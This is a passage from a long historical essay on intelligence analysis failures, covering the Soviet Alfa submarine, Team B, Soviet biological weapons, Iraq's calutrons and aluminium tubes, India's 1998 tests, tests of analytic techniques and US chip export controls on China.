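Photographs showed "highly reflective" hull sections near the assembly shed. Similar pieces later turned up at Severodvinsk, a yard far to the north linked to Leningrad by inland waterway. Lord went back through years of reports, looking for shiny or oddly coloured submarine parts, altered assembly halls, unusual tank cars on the railways and rising production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. He ruled out ordinary steel, which turns almost black outdoors, as well as aluminium, stainless steel and glass fibre, and concluded that the hull was titanium. Norman Polmar and Kenneth Moore's history *Cold War Submarines* (2004) describes an American naval attaché picking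 up a piece of scrap from the Sudomekh yard that proved to be titanium.

The sceptics had a good technical argument. Hot titanium reacts with air, which makes welds brittle, so welders have to shield it, usually with argon. Most experts accepted that Soviet workers could weld small titanium parts for aircraft or missiles in sealed chambers, but thought it impossible to weld a submarine hull in a dirty shipyard. CIA analysts, however, had already concluded in a 1971 study that the Soviets had learned to shape and weld heavy titanium plates.

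Analysts also expected Soviet submarine designers to avoid risk. The Soviet navy usually improved proven designs in small steps, and analysts thought a designer whose risky submarine failed would suffer for it. This was a belief about how the Soviet Union differed from the United States, so it was not mirror-imaging. It was hard to give up because it was usually right.

In 1978 the CIA brought together analysts, naval engineers, metallurgists and submarine designers. One expert presented several dozen formulae from published sources to argue that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water, although they resist it exceptionally well. A few participants suggested that the shiny parts were covered in aluminium paint, or that the whole display was a deception. Many leading metallurgists still thought the welding was probably impossible.

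The engineers around Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American nuclear submarine programme, liked that conclusion. They also rejected reports that the Alfa had a crew of 15 to 45, because they thought it irresponsible to automate so many of a submarine's controls. The US Navy considered reactors cooled by liquid metal, which the Alfa seemed to have, less safe than its own. This concern had some basis, since the first Alfa's coolant leaked during sea trials and wrecked the boat. But these were reasons for Americans not to build such a submarine, and the Soviet navy was willing to take the risk.

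Thamm's team screened several thousand reports for mentions of titanium. Almost all the reports on the welding described how difficult it was, and the first Alfa had taken seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two. This fitted a yard struggling with a new method better than a deception. A second panel of outside experts again judged that the Soviets most likely could not mass-produce titanium hulls, but this time Naval Intelligence overruled the panel. In March 1979 American sensors tracked an Alfa travelling underwater at more than 40 knots. Two years later someone on the riverbank saw a sphere being lowered into another Alfa. Analysts worked out that it was an escape capsule for 37 to 39 men, which settled the question of the small crew.

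In January 1979 the head of the US Naval Sea Systems Command wrote that the assessment had saved $325 million in new torpedo designs.

Once Western observers accepted that the Alfa had a titanium hull, many expected too much of it. Axe gives the submarine's diving depth as 2,400 feet, but Polmar and Moore put it at about 1,300 feet, no deeper than some steel submarines. The titanium served mainly to save weight. Axe also writes that the Alfa's noisy machinery made it easy to detect. The Soviet Union built seven Alfas.

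### Team B

In 1976 the American government let outsiders challenge its estimates of the whole Soviet strategic effort. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted the board's first proposal for a rival assessment in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to one the next year.

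The board had reason for concern because the agencies, after overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, had then underestimated them. Garthoff records that in 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371.

Of the three outside panels, one dealt with missile accuracy, another with air defences, and the third, usually called Team B, with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B, which had twelve weeks to do its work. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. In its report, which the CIA later released, the team described its members as analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

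Team B's charge of mirror-imaging was mainly about nuclear war. Americans saw such a war as mutual suicide, but Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one and were building the forces to do it. It cited as evidence Soviet military writings, hardened command posts and a civil defence programme costing the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

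#### Missile accuracy

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads will land. Accuracy mattered because only a near hit could destroy an American missile in its underground silo. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a certain lethal radius, the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

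chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

Because the ratio is squared, a modest error in the CEP can greatly change the answer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares American estimates with figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who worked on arms policy. The last column below is an illustration, not Podvig's calculation, and assumes two warheads per silo, a lethal radius of 300 metres and no misfires.

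| Soviet missiles | Source of figure | CEP (metres) | Chance of destroying a silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with multiple warheads, in service from 1974 | American estimate, 1974 | 470 | 43% |
| | American estimates after 1976 | 400 | 54% |
| | Soviet records | 650–700 | 22–26% |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | American estimate | 220–280 | 80–92% |
| | Soviet records | 350–430 | 49–64% |

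The agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles before Team B began work. Team B argued that their estimate was too cautious, and the agencies then increased it, making the error worse. Podvig thinks this revision mattered little by itself. The agencies made the larger error when the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in 1977. They assumed these missiles were as accurate as they had expected a later generation to be.

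These figures supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American agencies reported in the early 1980s.

#### Bombers and submarine detection

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984; Garthoff gives the actual number as 235. The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire was meant to attack the United States or targets nearer home. Team B acknowledged evidence for nearer targets, including the small number of Soviet tanker aircraft and limited practice in refuelling. But it pointed out that the United States planned to send the FB-111, which had a shorter range, to the Soviet Union by refuelling it on the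 way. This was a fair argument about what the Backfire could do, but using it to infer what Moscow intended was the mirror-imaging that Team B accused others of. The Soviet Union kept the Backfire for targets in Europe and Asia.

The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of being able to find and track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that Moscow had invested heavily in detecting submarines by means other than sound, that American scientists had done little work on the subject, and that the chance of success was therefore not zero. This was reasonable, and American metallurgists were making the mistake it warned of with the Alfa. But Team B also found it "difficult to understand" that no such system had appeared and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, treating a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.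 No such threat emerged.

#### Critics and defenders

Garthoff, who had helped write some of the earlier estimates, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. For example, Team B argued that the civilian economy did not restrain Soviet strategic forces at all, but Soviet leaders had just cut the growth rate of military spending and did not raise the rate again for nine years. Senator Gary Hart, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Details leaked to the press within weeks.

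Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop defended Team B in the same volume. Moynihan thought it natural to choose critics when the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, and compared this to asking sceptics of the missile gap to review the estimates in 1962. Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which was right. This was a good objection, but the records that could show which side was right came out only after the Cold War, and on the technical questions they mostly contradicted Team B.

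Team B has a stronger case on doctrine. In January 1977 the agencies themselves agreed, in an estimate the CIA helped prepare, that the Soviet Union had not accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that a certain level of force is enough. Pipes's *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, pointed out that American leaders had by then moved away from that idea too. The 2025 introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a set of excerpts, argues that analysts still make the errors Team B identified.

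Soviet leaders' rejection of an American theory did not mean that they expected to win a nuclear war. When they chose new missiles around 1970, they debated whether to keep a vulnerable force that was useful only for a first strike. Podvig found that they decided to put missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive to strike back. Bush admitted at the time, in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, that there was very little hard evidence about Soviet objectives. Team B had found a real weakness in the estimates, but it substituted its own assumption for the missing evidence.

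### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed it, but the convention had no inspection system.

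*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws heavily on interviews with former participants. It describes how the Soviet Union expanded its programme just as it joined the ban on biological weapons. Leading scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. Much of Biopreparat's equipment would have suited a real vaccine factory, so analysts could not tell from satellite photographs what it was for.

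In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a nearby military laboratory, and in 1980 the American government asked Moscow for an explanation. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

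The outbreak was strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, but it revealed little about the size of the programme. Evidence of its size came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Other specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims, such as those about combining smallpox with Ebola, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme was very large.

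American mirror-imaging probably contributed to the underestimate. Anyone who accepted Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons had little reason to expect another nuclear power to want them. But in the 1980s the American government did formally accuse the Soviet Union of violating the convention. In 1981 it separately accused Soviet allies in Laos and Cambodia of using fungal toxins, which witnesses described as "yellow rain". That accusation now looks mistaken. Meselson and others found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of bee droppings.

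Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues dismissed Nixon's renunciation as a trick and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. They knew their own government had signed the convention and continued its programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how the belief in a secret American programme helped justify the Soviet work to the people doing it.

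Washington may also have encouraged the belief. Garthoff argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2000 that American double agents had told Moscow of a secret American programme as part of a deception campaign. If so, Soviet officials were relying on planted evidence as well as reasoning from their own programme, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American biological weapons sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. He saw that the American programme had ended long before. By his account, military colleagues still wanted to report signs of an active programme, without which their own would have been harder to defend.

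### Visible performance and hidden methods

The MiG-25 and the Alfa submarine led to opposite errors about titanium. The MiG-25 was made of steel, but many observers credited it with advanced materials because they saw how fast it flew and assumed that the rest of the aircraft was equally impressive. Metallurgists then refused to believe that the Alfa was made of titanium, because they doubted a manufacturing method that American yards did not use. Biopreparat was even harder to assess because its purpose was hidden as well as its methods.

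The pattern has exceptions. Team B overestimated Soviet work on detecting submarines without sound, which was both hidden and unfamiliar. The "yellow rain" alarm also concerned a hidden weapon. An analyst who had learned from the Alfa submarine to distrust sceptical experts would have misjudged both cases.

Lord was right because he had evidence that would have looked different if he had been wrong. A yard building ordinary steel submarines would not have left shiny hull sections outdoors for years or spent seven years on one small boat. Team B had no comparable evidence for a Soviet detection system, and it interpreted the absence of such a system in a way that no observation could have contradicted.

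## Iraq, India and the reform of analysis, 1991 to the 2020s

Between 1990 and 2002, American intelligence agencies underestimated a secret Iraqi nuclear programme, did not foresee an Indian nuclear test, and then reported an Iraqi programme that did not exist. Their memory of the first mistake contributed to the third. The US government then changed how its analysts work, and psychologists have since tested some of the methods it adopted.

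### Iraq's calutrons

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission, an official inquiry into later mistakes about Iraq, wrote in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies reached this date because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme.

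Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United Nations sent inspectors after Iraq's defeat in February 1991, and two of them, Davis and Kay, published an account the next year. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* put the programme's staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and its cost at perhaps 5 to 10 billion dollars. Iraq was enriching uranium mainly with calutrons, which American analysts had not looked for.

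Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 90 per cent or more for a weapon, and a calutron (short for California University cyclotron) does this with a magnet. The machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and sends the beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends it into a curve. The heavier atoms swing slightly wider, so after half a circle the two kinds land in different places and operators can collect them separately. The size of the curve follows from a simple formula:

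radius = √(2 × mass × voltage ÷ charge) ÷ magnetic field

Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235. The radius of an ion's path in a magnetic field varies with the square root of its mass, so the two paths differ in radius by about half that percentage. With a radius of one metre, about the size Iraq used, the two beams land only about 13 millimetres apart after a half-circle.

The method is also very slow. Iraqi engineers wanted each ion source, the part that produces the beam, to deliver 150 milliamps. A beam of that current carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, including less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. Even if it ran constantly and wasted nothing, one source would need more than 150 years to collect enough for a bomb. Raising the current makes the beams spread and overlap, so a bomb programme using this method needs many large magnets and a great deal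 of electricity.

The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but had serious trouble scaling them up and abandoned them soon after the war. Its analysts discounted the possibility that Iraq would use them because they considered the method slow and inefficient, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning a gas at high speed. Iraq was working on centrifuges too, but as a lower priority.

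Iraq had good reasons to choose the old method. Electricity was cheap, and some of its hydroelectric plants often stood idle. Export controls did not cover the parts, and the American technical details had been public for decades. Iraqi engineers added modern electronic controls, which they hoped would keep the machines running 55 per cent of the time. They ordered the iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them in Iraq. They rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they feared that buying the equipment would attract attention.

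American analysts had assumed that Iraq would share their country's priorities. They were right that calutrons were a poor way to build a large arsenal quickly, but Iraq wanted to make a bomb or two a year in secret, and the drawbacks mattered less for that purpose.

Analysts had also assumed that satellites would reveal such a large, power-hungry plant early, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had no missile defences or multiple fences, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. During the war the Americans thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at it, and photographs then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Its purpose became clear only after the war, when an engineer defected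 and described the calutrons. On 28 June 1991 inspectors climbed a water tower at a military compound and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors as they drove round the compound and photographed the trucks, which were carrying calutron parts.

In 1979, twelve years before inspectors uncovered Iraq's calutron programme, an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked detailed questions about an unusually large magnet. André Gsponer, a physicist who worked on the experiment that used it, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. By his own account, he tried without success to interest disarmament specialists. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) suggests that Western governments must have known about the programme and found it useful. It offers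 no direct proof, and the agencies' surprise in 1991 is easier to explain by most experts' dismissal of calutrons. Davis and Kay found that some experts still doubted that Iraq had relied on them even after inspectors had begun to uncover the evidence.

How close Iraq was to a bomb is less certain. When the war began, eight of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya were running. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* cites Iraq's declarations that it had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it close to weapons grade on average. The summary of Davis and Kay's article put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 machines perform as intended. If it had, the date estimated in November 1990 would have been about five years too late.

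### India's nuclear tests

On 11 May 1998 India began its first nuclear tests since 1974, surprising the American government. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, admitted that his agencies "did not get it right" (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998). He asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why.

The new Indian government, a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Jeremiah told reporters on 2 June that American intelligence officers and policymakers had both assumed that the party "would behave as we behave". They expected politicians to say one thing in a campaign and another once in office. They also saw no reason for India to test and lose economic benefits to sanctions. Jeremiah thought the BJP moved so fast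 partly because its previous spell in power had lasted only 13 days.

India also hid its preparations. In 1995 American officials had seen signs of a coming test and raised them with India, which did not go ahead. Jeremiah thought this had probably prevented a test but had also shown India what the Americans were looking for by satellite. Clark (2021), in a journal for former intelligence officers, says that scientists travelled to the test site in small groups under false identities and wore military fatigues there to look like maintenance crews in photographs. Indian diplomats told their American counterparts that India planned no test.

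The site had been busy on and off for years, so activity there was not alarming in itself. Jeremiah had ten analysts review the old evidence for about five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs of a test. Before the test, one analyst was regularly assigned to the subject.

When a reporter asked how much of this was an intelligence failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". The two probably reinforced each other, because officials who thought a test would be foolish had little reason to doubt diplomats who promised there would be none. But concealment cannot explain why the officials discounted a public election promise.

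Jeremiah recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts whenever there was a major change, such as the BJP's election, and that they consider contrary views more systematically. He conceded that some analysts would say they had already done this and had reached the same answer as in previous years. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* describes the conclusions of the reviews after the 1974 and 1998 tests as "strikingly similar", so the lessons of the first had evidently not lasted. Jeremiah also doubted that better intelligence would have let the United States talk India out of testing in 1998.

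### The aluminium tubes

The surprise of 1991 influenced assessments of Iraq for years. In 1997 the agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. They became more worried when UN inspectors left in 1998, but at the end of 2000 they still had no firm evidence that Iraq had revived its programme.

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were probably rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be casings for an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy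 Agency agreed with the Energy Department.

The army's experts on conventional weapons, at the National Ground Intelligence Center, made the CIA more confident by wrongly judging that the tubes' alloy, thick walls and tight manufacturing tolerances made them poor choices for rockets. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy in rockets. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as the casings of the Nasser 81, an Iraqi rocket 81 millimetres across. The Energy Department had published those dimensions in August 2001, but the center's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they did not know them.

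Iraq had probably copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications to see whether they matched the tubes. In early September 2002 the agency declined, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but badly. Their diameter was small, so Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make material for one bomb a year. The order was large enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and no country building its first bombs had run that many. The Energy Department also thought the walls were too thick. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminium rotors were the only kind it had made without extensive foreign help. The reply was reasonable, and the commission thought this part of the dispute was closer.

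The CIA and its allies also explained away evidence against the theory, so that in effect it came to count in the theory's favour. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story. Because Iraq had hidden its earlier programme so well, they attributed the lack of other evidence partly to more hiding.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, which concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the main conclusion. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion because of other purchases, a reassembled staff of scientists and reports about uranium from Africa. The commission called this position flawed because the other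 evidence was thin. The tubes became central to the American government's public case for war, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

After the invasion of March 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led search team, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were best explained by the rockets. The rockets were inaccurate and the head of military industry wanted quick results, so frightened engineers tightened the tubes' tolerances without finding out what was wrong. The head of Iraq's old enrichment programme said that rockets would have been useless as a cover story, because Iraq had difficulty importing anything.

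The WMD Commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons. It accepted that Iraq's record justified suspicion, but faulted analysts for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden into a presumption, so that they came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. It also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. On biological weapons, for example, nearly everything they believed about mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

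The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though how policymakers used the intelligence was outside its remit. The analysts' fear of being fooled again is enough to explain much of what happened. Officials later recalled that in 2002 analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They had learned that they could miss a hidden programme, so they accepted weaker evidence that one existed.

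### New rules and techniques

The reforms began before the commission reported. In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It put a new Director of National Intelligence over all the agencies, although many of their leaders resisted (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023, *The Future of Intelligence*). The act also required the agencies to make more use of alternative analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires all their analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. A later version assigns numerical ranges to words that express probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

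These rules encouraged analysts to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for examining a judgement. In a key-assumptions check, analysts write down what must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask how they know it and what would disprove it. In 1990 such a list might have included the belief that Iraq would not use an obsolete method, but only if analysts had noticed they were assuming it.

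A red team is a group that tries to reason as the rival would, or to attack the prevailing view. Its conclusions can depend heavily on who belongs to it, as the case of the tubes shows. According to a passage that National Review posted, apparently from Tenet's memoir, the CIA assembled a red team of people who had built centrifuges, and they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Their experience helped them judge whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, but it gave them little knowledge of rockets. A similar problem had arisen in 1976, when Team B was chosen from people who already took a grim view of the Soviet Union.

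The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer developed at the CIA in the 1970s. Analysts make a table with all the plausible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then judge how well each piece of evidence fits every explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help analysts choose, however striking it looks. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. They then test how far this result depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and name future events that would change their minds.

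This short version for the tubes uses facts available in September 2002. A score of −1 means the evidence is inconsistent with the explanation, and −2 means it is highly inconsistent. The scores are illustrative.

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq tried to buy the tubes despite sanctions | 0 | 0 |
| High-strength aluminium alloy | 0 | 0 |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | 0 | 0 |
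| Tolerances too tight for most rockets, too loose for Iraq's earlier centrifuges | −1 | −1 |
| Enough tubes for 100,000 or more centrifuges | −1 | 0 |
| Same dimensions as the Nasser 81 casing | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −1 |

The table strongly favours rockets, and the first three rows, which include some of the evidence that had most impressed the analysts, make no difference. But an army analyst who shared the center's mistaken beliefs would have filled it in differently. The alloy and the thick walls would both have counted against rockets, the row on the Nasser 81 would have been missing, and the table would have favoured centrifuges. The technique organises what analysts know and can prompt them to look for the fact that would decide between two explanations, but it cannot make them accept a suggestion to look for it.

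Deception causes a further difficulty. If an analyst adds a third column, for centrifuges disguised as rockets, Iraq's statements and the matching dimensions fit it perfectly, because a careful deceiver would have arranged them. The technique counts only evidence against each explanation and does not account for how likely the explanation was to begin with, so an elaborate theory that can fit any evidence scores well.

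Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, handles this better. Suppose an analyst is initially 80 per cent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an exact match with the rocket casing is 20 times more likely when the tubes are for rockets, the odds become 4 to 20, and the probability of centrifuges falls to about 17 per cent. An analyst who defended the centrifuge theory by calling the match a disguise would have to estimate how likely such a disguise was before the match was found.

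### Do the techniques work?

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called his method "surprisingly effective" and proven, but few people had tested it. The American and British governments still recommended it to their analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it most directly in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They recruited 50 analysts with an average of 14 months' experience from a British intelligence organisation and randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of training in the method. The other half were trained after the experiment.

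The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues about the man, such as his language. They also knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue. From this they could calculate that he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

| | Trained group (25) | Untrained group (25) |
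|---|---|---|
| Used all the relevant clues | 23 | 17 |
| Considered how well clues told the tribes apart | 20 | 8 |
| Tested how far their conclusion depended on particular evidence | 15 | 1 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 | 8 (of 24) |

The trained analysts were more thorough but hardly more accurate. Both groups did only a little better than the 25 per cent they would have scored by guessing. Training also seems to have led analysts to ignore the population figures, which were needed for the right answer but are not part of the method. Few of the 25 trained analysts followed the method as taught. Only five drew their conclusion solely from the evidence against each tribe, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. The groups were so small that training could have raised or lowered the share of right answers by up to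 about 25 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot show that the method is useless, but it does give intelligence agencies a reason to test it properly before relying on it.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. The trained group rated the usefulness of the clues better, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less likely to add up properly. Two simple statistical corrections helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and then averaging the answers of several analysts, cut the average error by 61 per cent. Both papers describe one experiment, so they do not count as two separate findings against the method.

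Other experiments have produced similar results. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the analysis of competing hypotheses did not reduce the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), a study of criminal evidence, found that people with and without the method both paid more attention to evidence of innocence, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants given the method also failed to apply it properly.

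Training in probability has a better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies sponsored. Less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than an untrained control group. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not).

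Real intelligence forecasts can also be quite accurate. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study comparing 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with later events. The analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what would not. Their main fault was underconfidence: events they called likely happened even more often than their probabilities implied. Work on more than 2,000 forecasts found the same fault, and much of it disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities more extreme.

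That advice would have been dangerous in October 2002, when a majority of agencies were moderately confident of something false. The Canadian analysts mostly forecast political and military events whose outcomes soon became known, so their accuracy may not carry over to estimates of secret technology. This is hard to check by the same method, because analysts make few judgements about whether a country has a hidden weapons programme, and often nobody learns the answer for decades. Even if researchers could find 20 such judgements rated 70 per cent likely, anywhere from about 10 to 18 could turn out true by chance if the analysts were well calibrated, so the researchers could not tell good calibration from moderately bad.

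The experiment with the tribes also left out what made the real cases hard. It gave the analysts every hypothesis, whereas in 1990 almost nobody had considered that Iraq might be using calutrons. The prisoner had taken a truth serum, so the analysts did not face deception like India's in 1998. The percentages they were given were correct, unlike the army center's beliefs about rocket alloys. A technique that failed on the simpler task might still help analysts notice a missing hypothesis, but nobody has shown that it does.

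Averaging estimates cancels out errors only when people make different ones. In 2002 the CIA grew more confident because the army's rocket experts agreed with it, and most of the other agencies shared the same suspicion of Iraq. The average of the agencies' probabilities would have been lower than the CIA's because the State Department's bureau had doubts, but it would still have suggested that Iraq was running a programme that it had abandoned eleven years earlier.

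## Chips, copying and Chinese AI, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making them. The policy depended on the assumption that chips were a bottleneck for Chinese AI. Officials reasoned that a model's ability depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run it. Large amounts of compute require advanced chips, which China could not make itself, so limiting chips would limit Chinese AI. Another assumption, that Chinese laboratories advance mainly by copying American models, spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models in the winter of 2024–25.

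### The case for restricting chips

There was good evidence that a model's ability depends on compute. Researchers had published scaling laws, formulae that predict how a language model improves with more training text, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that developers' computing resources were growing about 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth another threefold.

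The second estimate weakens the case for controls. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer needs only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level, so a country short of chips can get there by waiting. If its compute stays fixed and it learns of every improvement at once, the wait is roughly:

delay in years = ln (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln 3

In a simple model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind, and one with a hundredth about four. In this model, chip controls can keep a rival behind but cannot stop it from advancing.

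The link between compute and advanced chips was also sound, though less absolute. A developer can replace one fast chip with several slower ones. But training spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so using more chips means more waiting and more electricity.

Officials had reason to think they could control the supply of AI chips. The American company Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market. TSMC in Taiwan made Nvidia's best chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands sold the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and it had never delivered one to China.

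The first mistake was underestimating how quickly Nvidia could adapt. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. According to CSIS's government sources, officials expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new chip for China would take Nvidia years. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can disable faulty parts after manufacture. It blew some of the fuses on its A100 chip to slow the exchange of data, left the processing power unchanged and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, needed only a slight redesign.

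Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not stop the sales until October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules replaced the test of data-exchange speed with a test of performance density. In the intervening year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded nine billion dollars, although not all of that came from AI chips.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre chips

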